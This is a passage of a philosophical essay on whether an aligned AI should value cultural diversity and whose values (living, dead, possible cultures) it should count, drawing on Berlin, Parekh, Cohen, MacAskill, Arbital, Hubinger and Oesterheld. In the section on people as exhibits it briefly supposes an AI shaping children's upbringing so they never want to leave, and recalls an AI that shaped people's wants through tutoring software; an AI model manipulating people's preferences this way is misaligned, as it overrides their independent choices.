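Moral uncertainty is another instrumental reason for diversity. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that we have almost no idea what the best achievable future would look like, so committing to one vision now would be a great mistake. He would aim instead for "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best outcome, and he thinks many moral views would probably flourish there.

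These reasons would no longer apply if a superintelligence worked out which society was best for everyone and could protect it against any disaster, because there would be no need for experiments or insurance. Anyone who would still be sorry to lose the other 999 societies values diversity for its own sake, and needs a different kind of argument.

### Goods that one society can't combine

Isaiah Berlin was a British philosopher and historian of ideas, famous for defending liberalism and pluralism (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Isaiah Berlin*). In *On the pursuit of the ideal*, an address he gave in Turin, Berlin (1988) discussed the old hope of a perfect society that has every good thing at once, which he thought made no sense. He wrote in *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, the version in his book *The Crooked Timber of Humanity*, that "Some among the Great Goods cannot live together."

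Schneiderman (2014) quotes several of Berlin's examples of conflicting values. Justice is not fully compatible with mercy, spontaneity gets in the way of careful planning, and knowledge can conflict with happiness, since learning that you have an incurable disease won't make you happier. Berlin believed that such conflicts are inherent in the values, so if he was right, a superintelligence couldn't remove them.

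Any one society therefore has to give up some goods to have others, but a world of many societies could give up fewer. One society could be orderly and well planned, another spontaneous and a little chaotic, and another could value mercy so highly that it let some criminals go. But Berlin's argument doesn't quite show that diversity is valuable for its own sake. It explains why a uniform world would lack some good things, but not why each good thing should exist somewhere. If everyone would be just as happy in the orderly society, a defender of diversity still has to argue that a world without spontaneity has lost something. Some conflicts would also remain in a world of many societies. Berlin mentions people who sought glory in battle, and a society devoted to that would need enemies, which would be hard on neighbours who wanted peace.

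The political theorist Bhikhu Parekh applied a similar thought to whole cultures. In *What is multiculturalism?*, he holds that each culture realises only a limited range of human capacities and emotions and offers an understanding of only part of human life. Oxford University Press' *Key thinker* traces his theory to his mentor, the philosopher Michael Oakeshott, and to Gandhi's writing on cultural diversity.

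Parekh says that a culture needs others to understand itself better, stretch its imagination, and resist the temptation to think itself perfect. These benefits are instrumental, but Piper (2001), in *Rethinking multiculturalism*, reads Parekh's book of the same name as resting on the idea that cultural diversity is valuable in itself. The difference would matter if an AI could show people convincing, detailed recordings of every past culture. A single global society could learn from the recordings, and that might be enough if diversity is valuable only for what people learn from it. It wouldn't be enough if diversity is valuable in itself, because nobody would be living in those ways any more.

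Parekh claims only that no culture is wholly worthless and that none is so perfect that it may impose itself on the others. He doesn't claim that all cultures are equally rich or deserve equal respect. On his reasoning, a newly invented culture would be just as welcome as an existing one, because it could realise capacities that no existing culture does.

### Keeping what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defended a bias in favour of keeping existing valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, quotes Cohen's example of a person who destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one. Cohen thought this person treats the statue as a mere container for beauty, when they ought to care about the statue itself.

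Cohen allowed that a large enough gain could justify a replacement. Suppose a culture is worth 100 and the bias in its favour is 20. An AI could replace it with a new culture worth 130, but not with one worth 115, because the gain of 15 is smaller than the bias. A culture that doesn't exist has no bias in its favour, so on this view designers should protect existing cultures before creating possible ones.

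In *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of a collection of Cohen's essays, Bader (2013) explains that Cohen's bias towards "existing" things also covers things that will exist in the future, provided that their existence doesn't depend on the choice we are making. A culture that will arise in 2300 whatever the AI does therefore has the same protection as a present one, while a culture that will arise only under one of the AI's plans has none. But a superintelligence that shapes the long-run future will affect nearly every later culture, so in practice Cohen's view would protect present cultures and hardly any others.

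Bader objects that if a thing gains extra value by existing, its replacement will gain extra value too once it exists, so the bias may cancel out. The bias can also make mistakes permanent. In the example, an AI should replace the culture worth 100 with the one worth 130. If it wrongly chooses the one worth 115, that culture will then have its own bias of 20, and the AI should no longer replace it with the one worth 130, because the gain is only 15. Bader suggests that existing things have a status we should respect, rather than extra value to add to the total. A rule against destroying cultures would express such a status, and the AI could follow it without calculating what each culture is worth.

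Nebel also objects that Cohen's principle gives no reason to restore what people have lost, which is more troubling for anyone who cares about destroyed cultures. Suppose scholars find a forged second book of Aristotle's *Poetics* and could exchange it for the lost original. Cohen's principle favours keeping the forgery, provided it has some value of its own, because the forgery exists. Similarly, if conquerors wiped out a people's way of life and built a valuable society on the land, the principle would favour keeping the conquerors' society and would not support survivors who wanted the old one back.

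Nebel considers two other versions. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks we have reason to preserve valuable things that we actually value, which makes a culture's protection depend on the attachments of living people. Nebel himself would preserve, for their own sake, valuable things that can fare well or badly. People clearly can, but it is doubtful that a culture can, apart from its members. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, explains many of Cohen's cases more simply by proposing that a thing's history can be part of its final value. An old language would then be worth more than an equally expressive new one because people had used it for a thousand years. This seems the most useful version for an AI, since it also gives a reason to restore a lost language. But it doesn't directly favour diversity, because if one culture had by far the richest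 history, protecting history might mean protecting mainly that culture.

### When more of the same adds less

Population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different people in them, supplies the step missing from Berlin's argument. The philosopher William MacAskill has been working on a theory in this field with Christian Tarsney, and he published a draft, *The Saturation View* (2026), through Forethought, a research institute. He compares two worlds with the same number of people. In Variety, everyone has an excellent life and hardly any two lives are alike. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety.

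He thinks Variety is better, but nearly every standard theory disagrees. Suppose the lives in Variety range from 95 to 100 in welfare.

1. Raise every life in Variety to 100. Nobody loses and nearly everyone gains, so the new world is better.
2. The new world and Homogeneity now have the same number of people, all at 100. If only welfare levels matter, the two are equally good.
3. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety.

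Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say that the kinds of lives people lead matter, as well as how well those lives go. MacAskill accepts this and compares it with valuing nature. Someone who thinks a forest has value in itself may also judge a world worse even though everyone in it is slightly better off.

He expects the choice to become a practical one if digital minds become possible. A future civilization could search for the kind of mind that gets the most welfare from each unit of resources and copy it without end. According to theories on which only welfare matters, it should do this.

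MacAskill gives four arguments for valuing variety.

- Imagine a moment more wonderful than anything humans have experienced so far. It never happens, because the same resources can produce a moment that is very slightly better, and the whole universe repeats that one. He feels that something has been lost.
- Most of us, given an extremely long life, would choose many different wonderful experiences over endless repetition of the best one, even if we could never get bored.
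- Michelangelo's *David* seems to have added more to the world than its thousandth copy, and the first trip to the South Pole more than the thousandth.
- A theory that values variety can avoid other problems, including the Repugnant Conclusion, which is the claim that a huge population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one with wonderful lives.

The argument from a single long life is probably the most persuasive, but a person who chooses variety gets to enjoy all of it. If variety is spread over a billion people, each of them has only one life and nobody enjoys the whole range. MacAskill appeals to a tradition in ethics that judges an outcome by imagining one observer who lives through every life in it. Unless we accept that device, the case for variety between people is weaker than the case for variety within a life. The example of *David* also has another explanation.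 We may admire the original because making it was a great achievement, without thinking that the awe of someone looking at a perfect copy is worth any less.

In the theory, all possible kinds of experience form a map, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience lights up its own place on the map and a small area around it. Each further experience of the same kind brightens that area by less than the one before, and the brightness can never pass a ceiling. The value of a world is the total light from good experiences minus a total for bad ones, calculated the same way.

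MacAskill illustrates this with a grid of nine cells, in which *x* units of welfare give a cell a brightness of *x*/(*x* + 1). In his example, a strong experience spreads its welfare evenly over its own cell and those touching it. If 54 units of welfare go into a single kind of experience in the middle of one side of the grid, six cells receive 9 units each. Each has a brightness of 0.9, so the world is worth 5.4. Doubling the welfare to 108 raises this only to about 5.7, and no amount could raise it to 6. If the original 54 units are instead spread equally over the eight kinds of strong experience around the edge, all nine cells receive welfare and the world is worth about 7.6.

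Other theories also make extra lives add less, for different reasons. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) describes an older family of "variable value" views, on which each additional life adds less as the population grows. This decline depends on the number of people rather than their similarity, so the ten-billionth person adds less than the first even if nobody like her has ever lived. *Eigenism* (2026) does account for similarity, by dividing the credit for shared information among everyone who has it. In its example, the contribution of *M* barely happy newcomers to a society of *N* people depends on the fraction *M*/(*N* + *M*). For a society of 1,000, that fraction is 0.5 with a thousand newcomers and 0.999 with 999,000, and it never reaches 1.

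It is less clear how much any of this supports a diversity of cultures. MacAskill's default version counts experiences, and two cultures with different gods and languages may offer mostly the same experiences of love, grief, hunger and pride. He also assumes that brightness rises almost in proportion to the number of similar experiences until that number is very large. A few billion people might not come close to that number, in which case his theory would matter for a civilization spread over galaxies but have little relevance to Earth. *Replication Ethics* (2017) goes further and considers it plausible that, on any sensible measure, any two human lives in the near future are infinitely far apart. Two farmers in the same village would then already count as completely different, and moving one of them to another culture would not make them count as more different. The paper strongly urges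 caution about using such ideas to justify changing present societies.

MacAskill also acknowledges that he chose parts of the theory because they give the results he wants. The theory avoids the Repugnant Conclusion by assuming that barely good experiences can light up only a small part of the map. His fourth argument is therefore the weakest, because avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion gives only limited support to a theory designed to avoid it.

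### Dividing a hundred units among cultures

As a simpler model of what the idea would mean for cultures, suppose an AI has 100 units of resources to divide among them, and a culture with *n* units is worth the square root of *n*. Doubling a culture's resources then raises its value by only about 41%.

| Number of equal cultures | Units each | Value of each | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
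| 4 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| 25 | 4 | 2 | 50 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1,000 |

For *k* equal cultures the total is 10 times the square root of *k*, so it keeps rising as the cultures get smaller. Taken literally, the model implies that everyone should have at least one private culture. That is absurd, because a culture needs enough people to keep a language alive, raise children and argue about what the traditions mean.

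The model therefore needs a minimum size for each culture. If a culture with fewer than 4 units is worth nothing, the best the AI can do is 25 cultures with a total value of 50. If the minimum is 25 units, the best it can do is four cultures with a total value of 20. Either way, the best arrangement makes every culture as small as the rule allows, so whoever sets the minimum also decides how many cultures there will be.

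The model also needs a measure of difference. Otherwise an AI could take one society, give each of its 25 towns a hat of a different colour, and claim to have raised the total from 10 to 50. The economist Martin Weitzman proposed a measure in *On Diversity* (1992) that prevents this. Start with one member of a group and add the others one at a time. Each new member adds its distance from the nearest member already included, and the group's diversity is the largest total that any order gives. Suppose cultures A and B are 1 apart, and C is 10 from both. If we start with A, C adds 10 and then B adds 1, for a total of 11. Losing B would lower the total by only 1, while losing C would lower it by 10.

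Weitzman's method requires distances between cultures but doesn't provide a way to measure them. Two peoples may be close in language but far apart in religion. Parekh adds that every culture contains several traditions whose followers argue with one another, so two traditions within one culture may be further apart than two cultures.

Cultures may also differ in quality. Suppose there are only two, and the AI judges one to be three times as valuable as the other at any given size. It therefore maximises 3√*a* + √*b*, where *a* and *b* are their shares and *a* + *b* = 100. At the best split, a small shift either way gains nothing. This happens when √*a* is three times √*b*, so *a* is nine times *b* and the split is 90 to 10. The total is about 31.6, compared with 30 if the favoured culture gets everything and 28.3 if each gets half.

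This result should worry a defender of diversity for two reasons. First, a culture's best share depends on the square of its rating, so a modest difference in rating becomes a large difference in resources. If, as Parekh holds, cultures are not all equally rich, some could get very little. Second, keeping the less favoured culture adds only 1.6 to a total of 30, and even that gain can disappear if the culture needs a minimum share to survive. If it needs at least 36 units, the best split that keeps it is 64 to 36, which gives 24 + 6 = 30, so keeping it gains nothing. If it needs more than 36, the AI would do better to let it die out.

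The square root is only one possible choice. With it, a single culture given 10,000 units would be worth 100, as much as a hundred cultures with one unit each, so a large enough uniform world can make up for any loss of variety. MacAskill's ceiling rules that out. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked why value should have a ceiling rather than grow logarithmically, ever more slowly but without limit. The reader granted that a logarithm would bring back the Repugnant Conclusion, though only with a far larger population. The ceiling is necessary if no amount of repetition could replace a lost way of life, but people who feel that adding a happy person is always good will resist it.

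### People as exhibits

Suppose an AI looks after a mountain village of 400 people who speak a language found nowhere else. Half of the children want to move to the city, where they would be exactly as happy as at home, but the language will die if they go. If diversity is valuable for its own sake and nobody's welfare is at stake, the AI has a reason to make them stay and preserve the language for someone else's purposes, and apparently no reason to let them leave.

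Jeremy Waldron's and Brian Barry's well-known criticisms of multiculturalism support this complaint. In *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992), Waldron argued that people need cultural materials to make sense of their lives, but don't need to get them all from one culture. A person can read Russian novels, cook Thai food and practise a religion from a third culture. He also warned that people who try to preserve a culture tend to preserve a favourite version of it, although living cultures change all the time. In *Culture and Equality* (2001), Barry defended the same basic rights for everyone and denied that being part of a culture helps to justify a practice. He cared about how individuals fare and held that cultures have no claims of their own.

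Waldron's cosmopolitan life doesn't have to make the world uniform. Ten cities could each have a different religion, or each could have all ten. The cities would be much more alike in the second case, but the same ten religions would exist, so the two cases might be equally valuable under a theory like MacAskill's. Cosmopolitans threaten diversity only if mixing eventually blends the ten religions into one. That can happen, but mixing also creates new things, such as jazz.

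The complaint about exhibits applies most strongly to theories that judge people's lives by what they add to a collection. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents*, a critique of MacAskill, describes his theory as a map on which each life lights up a region and further lives of the same kind add less and less. The village child would object that filling in a map isn't the purpose of her life. Her life also matters just as much to her if a million others live one like it.

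A defender can reply that something can have final value without giving anyone the right to force others to produce it. Many people think great music is valuable in itself, but they wouldn't force anyone to compose it. The AI could pay for schools that teach in the village language, or make the village a more attractive place to stay, and then accept what the children decide. This answers the complaint as long as the AI treats their freedom as a limit on what it may do. If it weighs freedom against diversity instead, preserving a rare enough language could outweigh the freedom of a few children. And even if the AI may not use force, it could shape the children's upbringing so that they never want to leave, just as the AI with the tutoring software shaped people to want mines on the Moon.

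### Cruel cultures

A commenter on Hanson's blog listed practices that used to make societies deeply different, including slavery, ritual killings, the killing of daughters who had sex before marriage, and keeping women out of education. These have become rarer as societies have become more alike. The commenter considered family life, sex, violence and property the parts of culture that really matter, and predicted that modern states won't tolerate much variety in them.

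If difference is good in itself, the world lost something valuable when slavery disappeared. A defender could accept this and say that the loss was tiny compared with the suffering that ended, but it is better to say that only variety among good things has value. MacAskill's theory works roughly like that, because suffering counts against a world. But his default version treats good and bad alike, so a world with several kinds of torture is worse than one with the same total amount of a single kind. He leaves open whether that is right, and admits that the theory's implications for some very bad worlds are hard to accept.

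Designers would also need to distinguish cruel cultures from merely strange ones. Brian Tomasik, on his site Reducing Suffering, tests this distinction with an imaginary diary from 2120. Its author is an "em", a computer copy of a human brain, descended from a line of copies that companies selected for hard work. He finds art, romance and play pointless and is proud of fixing 48 software bugs in an hour. Tomasik thinks we should extend multiculturalism to such societies and begin to see them as valuable in their own right. In a later entry, the em is untroubled by an experiment that left one altered brain screaming in pain while his team studied it. Tomasik would not tolerate this, because he keeps some moral principles, such as avoiding extreme suffering, whatever a culture thinks of them.

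In *Political theory and the multicultural society*, Parekh draws a similar line and explains how to defend it. He criticizes liberals who require every culture to accept a minimum set of liberal principles. It is unfair to demand these principles of people who aren't liberals unless they can be shown to bind everyone, in which case they aren't especially liberal and societies can insist on them everywhere. A ban on slavery belongs in a minimum that binds everyone, but a preference for individual careers over family duty probably doesn't.

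This limit may cost much less diversity than the commenter's list suggests. A ban on slavery removes one way of organizing work and leaves a great many others, including some that nobody has tried. (Whether an AI should learn values from cruel cultures is a separate matter from whether it should help such cultures to exist.)

### Many communities with free exit

Robert Nozick's proposal in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) seems to deal with both the exhibits and the cruelty. He argued that people differ too much for any one community to be the best for all of them, so he described a framework in which people can found any kind of community they like and try to attract members, but can't force anyone to join or stay. *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (Ramsahoye, 2026) quotes his conclusion that "utopia will consist of utopias, of many different and divergent communities."

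With free exit, the village children can leave, so nobody has to stay just to preserve the culture. Communities that treat people badly will tend to lose them. But an adult can use this right more easily than a six-year-old, and a woman who never learned to read may not know that other places would take her in. Free exit therefore needs outside support, such as schooling, money for the journey and somebody who checks that people really can leave. Communities that want to keep their children away from outside ideas will see those checks as interference.

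Free exit also doesn't guarantee diversity. If 5% of a small community leaves for the big city in each generation and nobody moves the other way, half the community will be gone after 14 generations, or about 350 years. Thousands of communities could shrink like this without anyone using force. Someone who values diversity for its own sake would regret that result, but Nozick could accept it, because his framework protects people's choices rather than any particular outcome.

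Ramsahoye examines how advanced AI might upset such a framework, using two variables: how well communities maintain their own cultures, and how easily people and ideas move between them. In the best case, both are high. If ideas move freely but communities can't maintain their own cultures, one culture may take over everywhere. This could happen because its ideas spread fastest, because a state that led in AI imposed them, or because everybody came to prefer the same attractive vision. Even if that vision were good, the world would miss out on values that later cultures might have discovered.

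Communities could preserve their cultures by closing their borders to people and information, with AI systems screening every message, but their members would be unable to leave. Ramsahoye imagines states going further and creating new members whose values are designed to fit the community. Everyone would still have the right to leave, but nobody would want to. That right protects people only if they form their wishes with some independence from their community, and a powerful enough AI could take that independence away.

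### Counting every culture doesn't make the future diverse

An AI that follows people's values will promote diversity only as far as those people care about it. If most people alive now would regret a uniform future, the AI will take that into account without any special instruction. If they wouldn't, a designer who thinks diversity has final value would have to build that value in, imposing a personal view on everyone else. Giving every possible culture a say might avoid this problem because their values differ so much, but whether the result is varied depends on the rule for aggregating those values.

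Suppose the AI counts 100 cultures equally and has 100 units to allocate, each culture wants to live in its own way, and the square-root values still apply.

- If the AI holds a vote and gives everything to the winner, one culture gets 100 units and the world is worth 10.
- If the AI divides the resources equally, each culture gets one unit and the world is worth 100.
- If the AI acts only on what all of them agree on, it will prevent disasters and perhaps keep the air clean, but it won't choose among their ways of life. The world could end up worth anything from 10 to 100, depending on who is strongest, richest or most persuasive afterwards.

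Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) comes closest to acting only on what people agree on, because it leaves them alone where they differ. Counting more cultures would, if anything, reduce what they all agree on, so the AI would do less and leave more of the outcome to whoever already has power. A culture that exists only as a possibility has no power, so unless the AI sets resources aside for it, its preferences could be counted without anyone ever living the way its members would have.

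Even dividing the resources produces variety only if the cultures use their shares differently, and they might not if reflection led them all to want the same things. Some cultures also want a uniform world because they believe everyone ought to share their faith. If the resources are divided, such a culture can live by its faith on its own unit but can't impose it on the other 99. This gives supporters of diversity a good reason to want divided resources, and the reason is just as strong if only people alive now are counted.

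## Can the living be left to include everyone else?

An AI that works out what living people would want on reflection may find that they want it to count the dead, the unborn or the people of other possible cultures, and it would then count them. Defenders of starting with only the living therefore say that designers can let living people decide who else should count.

Arbital makes this argument about mammals, and it applies equally well to the dead.

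1. After learning the facts and hearing the arguments, the living would either want to count the dead or not.
2. If they would, the AI will count the dead without any special instruction.
3. If they wouldn't, counting the dead was a mistake, and a designer who built it in may have made that mistake permanent.
4. Either way, the designer has no reason to build it in.

The third step is the doubtful one. Arbital bases it on an ethical theory that someone who asks what is right is really asking about her own extrapolated volition. Suppose Alice would still want to count the dead after any amount of reflection, while most other people wouldn't. By this theory, Alice is correct when she says that the dead ought to count, yet the AI leaves them out. The majority's disagreement would show that she is mistaken only if reflection would lead everyone to the same answer.

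Arbital's other reply to someone like Alice is that the programmers have no particular reason to listen to her over anyone else. That is a fair way to treat Alice and her neighbours, but it doesn't show that the result is fair to the dead.

Leaving people out can also be a permanent mistake. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret argues that doubt about whether a being matters is no reason to exclude it, because excluding a being that does matter could harm it. However, a mistaken inclusion may be harder to reverse, since the newcomers could vote and would probably vote to stay. Yudkowsky didn't want the starting procedure to have already taken any "one-way steps". If the AI gave each of the dead an equal vote, the living could never outvote them to reverse that decision. This is a good reason to start with a small group, provided that the group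 would enlarge itself when it should.

### Who votes on who votes

Baum argues that designers cannot leave it to the procedure to settle who has standing. A procedure can include that question, but how it handles the question depends on how the designers set it up, including who takes part at the start. He gives the example of the men who voted to let women vote.

Both sides can use this example. Defenders of delegation can point out that an all-male electorate did eventually admit women. Extrapolation might have brought that change sooner by giving the men the relevant facts and arguments at the outset. A slow change of mind would also do less damage, since the AI is supposed to finish extrapolating before it acts, whereas the men kept making laws for women while still deciding.

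But women took part in the argument long before they could vote. They wrote, petitioned and marched, and they were the voters' mothers, wives and colleagues. If men gave way because the arguments were good, extrapolating the men should produce the same result. It might not if they gave way under pressure from women, because extrapolation adds knowledge and reflection but not pressure from people outside the base. The dead, the unborn and people who never existed can't apply any pressure. Baum's one-sentence example doesn't show which explanation is right.

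Most people now also think that women should have had the vote whatever men wanted. The third step of the delegation argument implies that a considered refusal by men would have shown that votes for women were a mistake. A defender can answer that men who fully understood the question would never have refused. That may be true, but we are confident of it partly because we already know which answer was right. We can be much less confident about what the living would decide about the dead, because people still disagree about the right answer.

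Moret makes a similar point with two imaginary proposals. Men-CEV extrapolates only the values of men, and CEO-CEV extrapolates only those of the chief executive of the company that builds the AI. Under either proposal, everyone else matters only as far as those in the base care about them after reflection. The men or the chief executive might care about everyone equally, but Moret thinks we would still reject both proposals if a wider base were available, because the chance that they wouldn't care enough is too large.

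Moret is concerned with animals and possible digital minds, so only part of the argument applies to humans. The argument depends on those left out having to live in the world the AI makes. That is true of people born later, and Moret would count all present and future beings that can feel, but it isn't true of the dead or of people who never exist. Moret also expects humans to neglect animals because people tend to care less about those who are distant from them and unlike them. Past and possible people are distant too, but they are still human, so the living might treat them better than they treat animals.

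Moret would include future beings by having the AI add each one to the base when it comes into existence. If the AI instead served everyone it expected to exist after it acted, it could create vast numbers of minds whose wishes are very easy to satisfy. The extrapolated wishes of those already in the base would determine which new beings it created. Future people would therefore get standing automatically, but the living would still control who they were. If men had been unable to deny women the vote but able to choose which women were born, they would still have had a great deal of power over the result.

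### What it costs to include someone

Living people who want to count others may have to give up some of their own influence to do it. Suppose the living bargain over the future with equal shares of influence. A fifth of them want the dead as a group to have a tenth of the total, and the rest don't care. The fifth who care must give up half their influence to provide that tenth, which leaves them with less say on every other subject, while the others keep their full shares. If only 5% of the living care, they can't provide a tenth even by giving up all their influence.

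Arbital defends leaving animals out, because other people may see no injustice in it, and expects that animals would lose little as a result. Few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence could provide for everybody, so even a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it. A small group could protect old graves in the same way. But a share of control is different, because any influence the dead gain has to come from somebody else. If inclusion depends on consent, outsiders are therefore more likely to receive small kindnesses than a share of control.

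How much agreement is required also matters. On Arbital's account, the AI would count the dead physicist Leo Szilard if a supermajority of the extrapolated living wanted it to. Suppose the threshold is two thirds and 55% of the living want to count the dead. If the AI starts without the dead, they stay out. If it starts with them and removing them also takes two thirds, they stay in, because only 45% want them removed. The starting rule decides the outcome whenever support is between one third and two thirds.

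Yudkowsky noticed a related danger. If people have to compromise on every change to the rules, they may never be able to remove the rule that requires compromise. He considered letting a large enough majority rewrite the whole procedure. That might help if 90% of the living wanted a wider base, but a 55% majority would probably be too small.

Designers could instead start with the wider group and let the living reject the result. Arbital briefly considers something like this for animals, with the project's contributors checking the result, but drops the idea because animals aren't sponsoring the project. In a human version, the AI would extrapolate everyone who has ever lived, and the extrapolated living could accept or reject the outcome but not edit it. They might reject it every time, because they would have more influence under the narrower rule. Arbital addresses this problem in its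 own contributors' veto by having the AI disregard any such preference for the fallback, so that contributors reject only results they find too horrible to allow. With that safeguard, the dead would not depend on the generosity of the living. But rivals would have to agree on the scheme in advance, and it is much harder to explain than "everyone alive gets one share."

### What Hubinger's two steps add

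Hubinger would have the living first decide who counts as human, then have the AI extrapolate the values of everyone who fits their definition. If the living would want to include the wider group, ordinary CEV would include it anyway, so fixing the two steps in advance adds little. If they wouldn't, the same people still decide in the first step, and they may choose a narrow definition.

Hubinger could escape part of the dilemma because his first step asks who is human, rather than who should share control. Someone might agree that a person who was never born would have been human, but not want that person to have a vote. If many people think this way, the two steps will produce a wider base than ordinary CEV. But the base would be wider because of how he worded the question, not because the living wanted to share control. The delegation argument is a warning against widening the base this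 way.

Extrapolated people would presumably also know how their answer would be used, and could define "human" narrowly to keep power for themselves. Designers could tell the AI to disregard that motive, much as Arbital does with its veto. But the AI would then be relying on what people would say if they didn't know something important, whereas extrapolation is meant to find out what they would want if they knew more.

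The order of the steps does at least appear in CEV. In Yudkowsky's version, the AI first works out which of his desires Fred would want it to take into account, and then works out what Fred wants. Hubinger uses a similar order for people instead of desires.

His main reply is about what people do before the AI starts. Ordinary CEV might widen the base, but a government can't be sure of that in advance. If it thinks the chance is 50%, helping its own supporters outlive everyone else is still worth about half as much as if it were certain that only the living would count. Most of that motive disappears if everyone knows that the AI will use the two steps and expects the living to define "human" broadly. So committing to the two steps in advance can be worthwhile even if the living would have widened the base anyway. The reply doesn't help if the living would have refused to widen the base,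 because rivals who expect a narrow definition have just as much reason to change who gets to write it.

### Letting the group grow or shrink

The commenter who wanted the extrapolation itself to widen or narrow the group would start with roughly everyone alive at some future moment and above a certain level of development. They suspected that the exact starting point would have little effect on how much weight distant ancestors received.

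Leaving this to the living could be a mistake if new members can vote on later admissions, because the result could then depend on the order of the votes. Suppose the living would admit the dead, and 60% of the living would also admit people from possible cultures, but only 20% of the dead would. If the AI asks about the possible cultures first, the living let them in. If it admits the dead first, they outnumber the living so heavily that support falls to about 23%, and the possible cultures stay out, even though nobody's opinion has changed. Designers could avoid this by letting only the original members vote on admissions, but they would then control the group permanently.

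A group that can shrink is more dangerous, because a majority could expel the minority, and then a majority of those left could expel more. If each round keeps 60% of the members, fewer than 8% of the original group remain after five rounds. People might be far too decent to do this after reflection, but anyone asked to support the project would probably want a guarantee. The usual rule is attractive in large part because it guarantees every living person a share. The starting threshold also weakens that guarantee, because infants below it would have to wait for others to let them in.

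The best version of this proposal seems to be one that lets the group grow but not shrink. It protects the living and still gives outsiders some chance of joining.

### Bargaining with people in other histories

Another commenter suggested that people in other branches of history could stay out of the base and bargain for what they want. Suppose Romans in one such branch want copies of their gods, built as AIs, to make converts here. Under Hubinger's proposal, our AI might simply set aside a star for them. The commenter thought they should have to trade for it.

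Caspar Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, proposed a way for people to cooperate without contact.

1. Twenty people receive the same letter and must reply without talking to one another. Anyone who cooperates gives each of the other 19 people $2, while anyone who refuses gets $5. Whatever the others do, refusing leaves a person $5 better off. But if they all refuse, they get $5 each, and if they all cooperate, they get $38 each.
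2. The letter adds that all twenty think alike about strange problems. A person who decides to cooperate should therefore expect more of the others to cooperate too. Her decision doesn't cause theirs, but it is evidence about what they will do.
3. Several theories in physics imply that the universe is enormous, or that there are many universes. If so, there are probably many beings who reason as we do but want different things.
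4. These beings can sometimes help one another cheaply. Someone who cares only about suffering, in a world that has little of it left, might be able to do one more unit of good by her own standards or 100 units by the standards of distant beings who value art and science. Somewhere else, an art lover may face the opposite choice.
5. If she helps the others, that is evidence that beings like her are helping too. They all do best if each of them pursues a weighted combination of everyone's aims.

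Whether cooperating is worthwhile depends on how strongly your choice is evidence of the other party's. With two parties, let *p* be the chance that the other cooperates if you do, and *q* the chance that they cooperate if you don't. To cooperate, you give up *c* and they gain *b*, and their cooperation would give you *b* too. You can expect *pb* if you cooperate and *qb* + *c* if you don't, so cooperating is better when *b* is greater than *c*/(*p* − *q*). This means *b* has to be more than 1.67 times *c* if the other party makes the same choice as you 80% of the time, and more than ten times *c* if they match you only 55% of the time. People from very different histories might not match us closely enough for many bargains to be worthwhile.

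Many people will object to the second step. On the standard view, a choice is only as good as what it causes, so the person who cooperates simply loses $5. Oesterheld accepts that no experiment can settle this, because the dispute is about what would have happened if people had chosen differently.

He doesn't require those we help to be able to help us in return. Helping them may be evidence that others, whom we can't help, are helping us. But he would leave out anyone who doesn't cooperate on this basis at all. Partners must also care about what happens in places they will never see, have values we can work out, and want something we can provide while losing less than they gain.

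These conditions rule out most of the people Hubinger wanted to include. A Bronze Age farmer in another history who never thought about people outside it would get nothing. People who don't exist in any branch would also get nothing, because they can't keep a bargain.

Partners from outside any human culture, such as aliens, also meet the conditions if they reason in the right way, and cruel people can meet them too. In one of Oesterheld's examples, twenty sadists play the game for hours of torture instead of dollars, and each does better by cooperating. This kind of bargaining rewards skill at bargaining, which is a poor test of whose values should count.

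Oesterheld compared two ways of getting an AI to cooperate like this. Designers could build in a compromise with distant beings, or they could give the AI a sound decision theory and let it work out the compromise. The second approach protects against the designers' mistakes, since an AI that found no such beings could stop spending resources on them. This is the delegation argument again, but stronger, because whether other beings exist is a question of fact. But he thought designers would still have to give the AI the right values, because its original values affect the compromise. Even an AI that bargained with every other branch would do so on somebody's behalf, so the designers would still have to choose whom to count. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of this research, now called evidential cooperation in large worlds, states that it is not a current priority for the centre.

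### Whether the starting group matters

Suppose designers could run the extrapolation several times with a different starting group each time: everyone alive today, everyone alive in 1300, men only, and a single chief executive. If every run ended with the same people counted and the same values, designers could safely leave the matter to the living. They could also leave it to any of the other groups, so they might as well choose the group that is easiest to agree on. If the runs ended differently, whoever chose the starting group would have chosen part of the outcome, and the people left out could fairly complain that nobody had asked them.

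The results might also be mixed. The starting groups might all forbid torture but disagree about mining the Moon, in which case delegation would be safe for decisions about torture but not for decisions about mining. Or they might all agree that the dead should count but disagree about how much. Because there are nearly 14 dead people for each living one, disagreeing about how much weight to give the dead could matter as much as disagreeing about whether to count them at all.

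Nobody can run this test today, but most people's reaction to CEO-CEV suggests they aren't sure that reflection would lead everyone to the same values. If they were, they wouldn't mind an AI that extrapolated only one executive's values. Defenders of the usual base can reply that eight billion people have far more varied values than one executive does, so a process that starts with all of them is much less likely to overlook something important. How much that variety helps depends on whether people from different cultures come to agree more or less as they reflect.

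## How possible cultures could be defined and weighted

There is no list of possible cultures comparable to a census of people alive now. Designers who wanted to count possible cultures would have to decide which beings are human, which ways of life are possible, how much influence each culture gets, and how to combine the cultures' preferences. Any of these decisions could affect what the AI does, such as whether it mines the Moon.

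### Which beings are human

To list people who may never exist, designers would need a test for who counts as human, which could be based on genes, psychology or descent. Counting living people rarely requires such a test, because nearly every case is obvious.

A genetic test would include anyone whose DNA is similar enough to ours, and designers would have to choose how similar is enough. A strict limit might exclude future people who had edited their genes to avoid disease, and a loose one might include Neanderthals.

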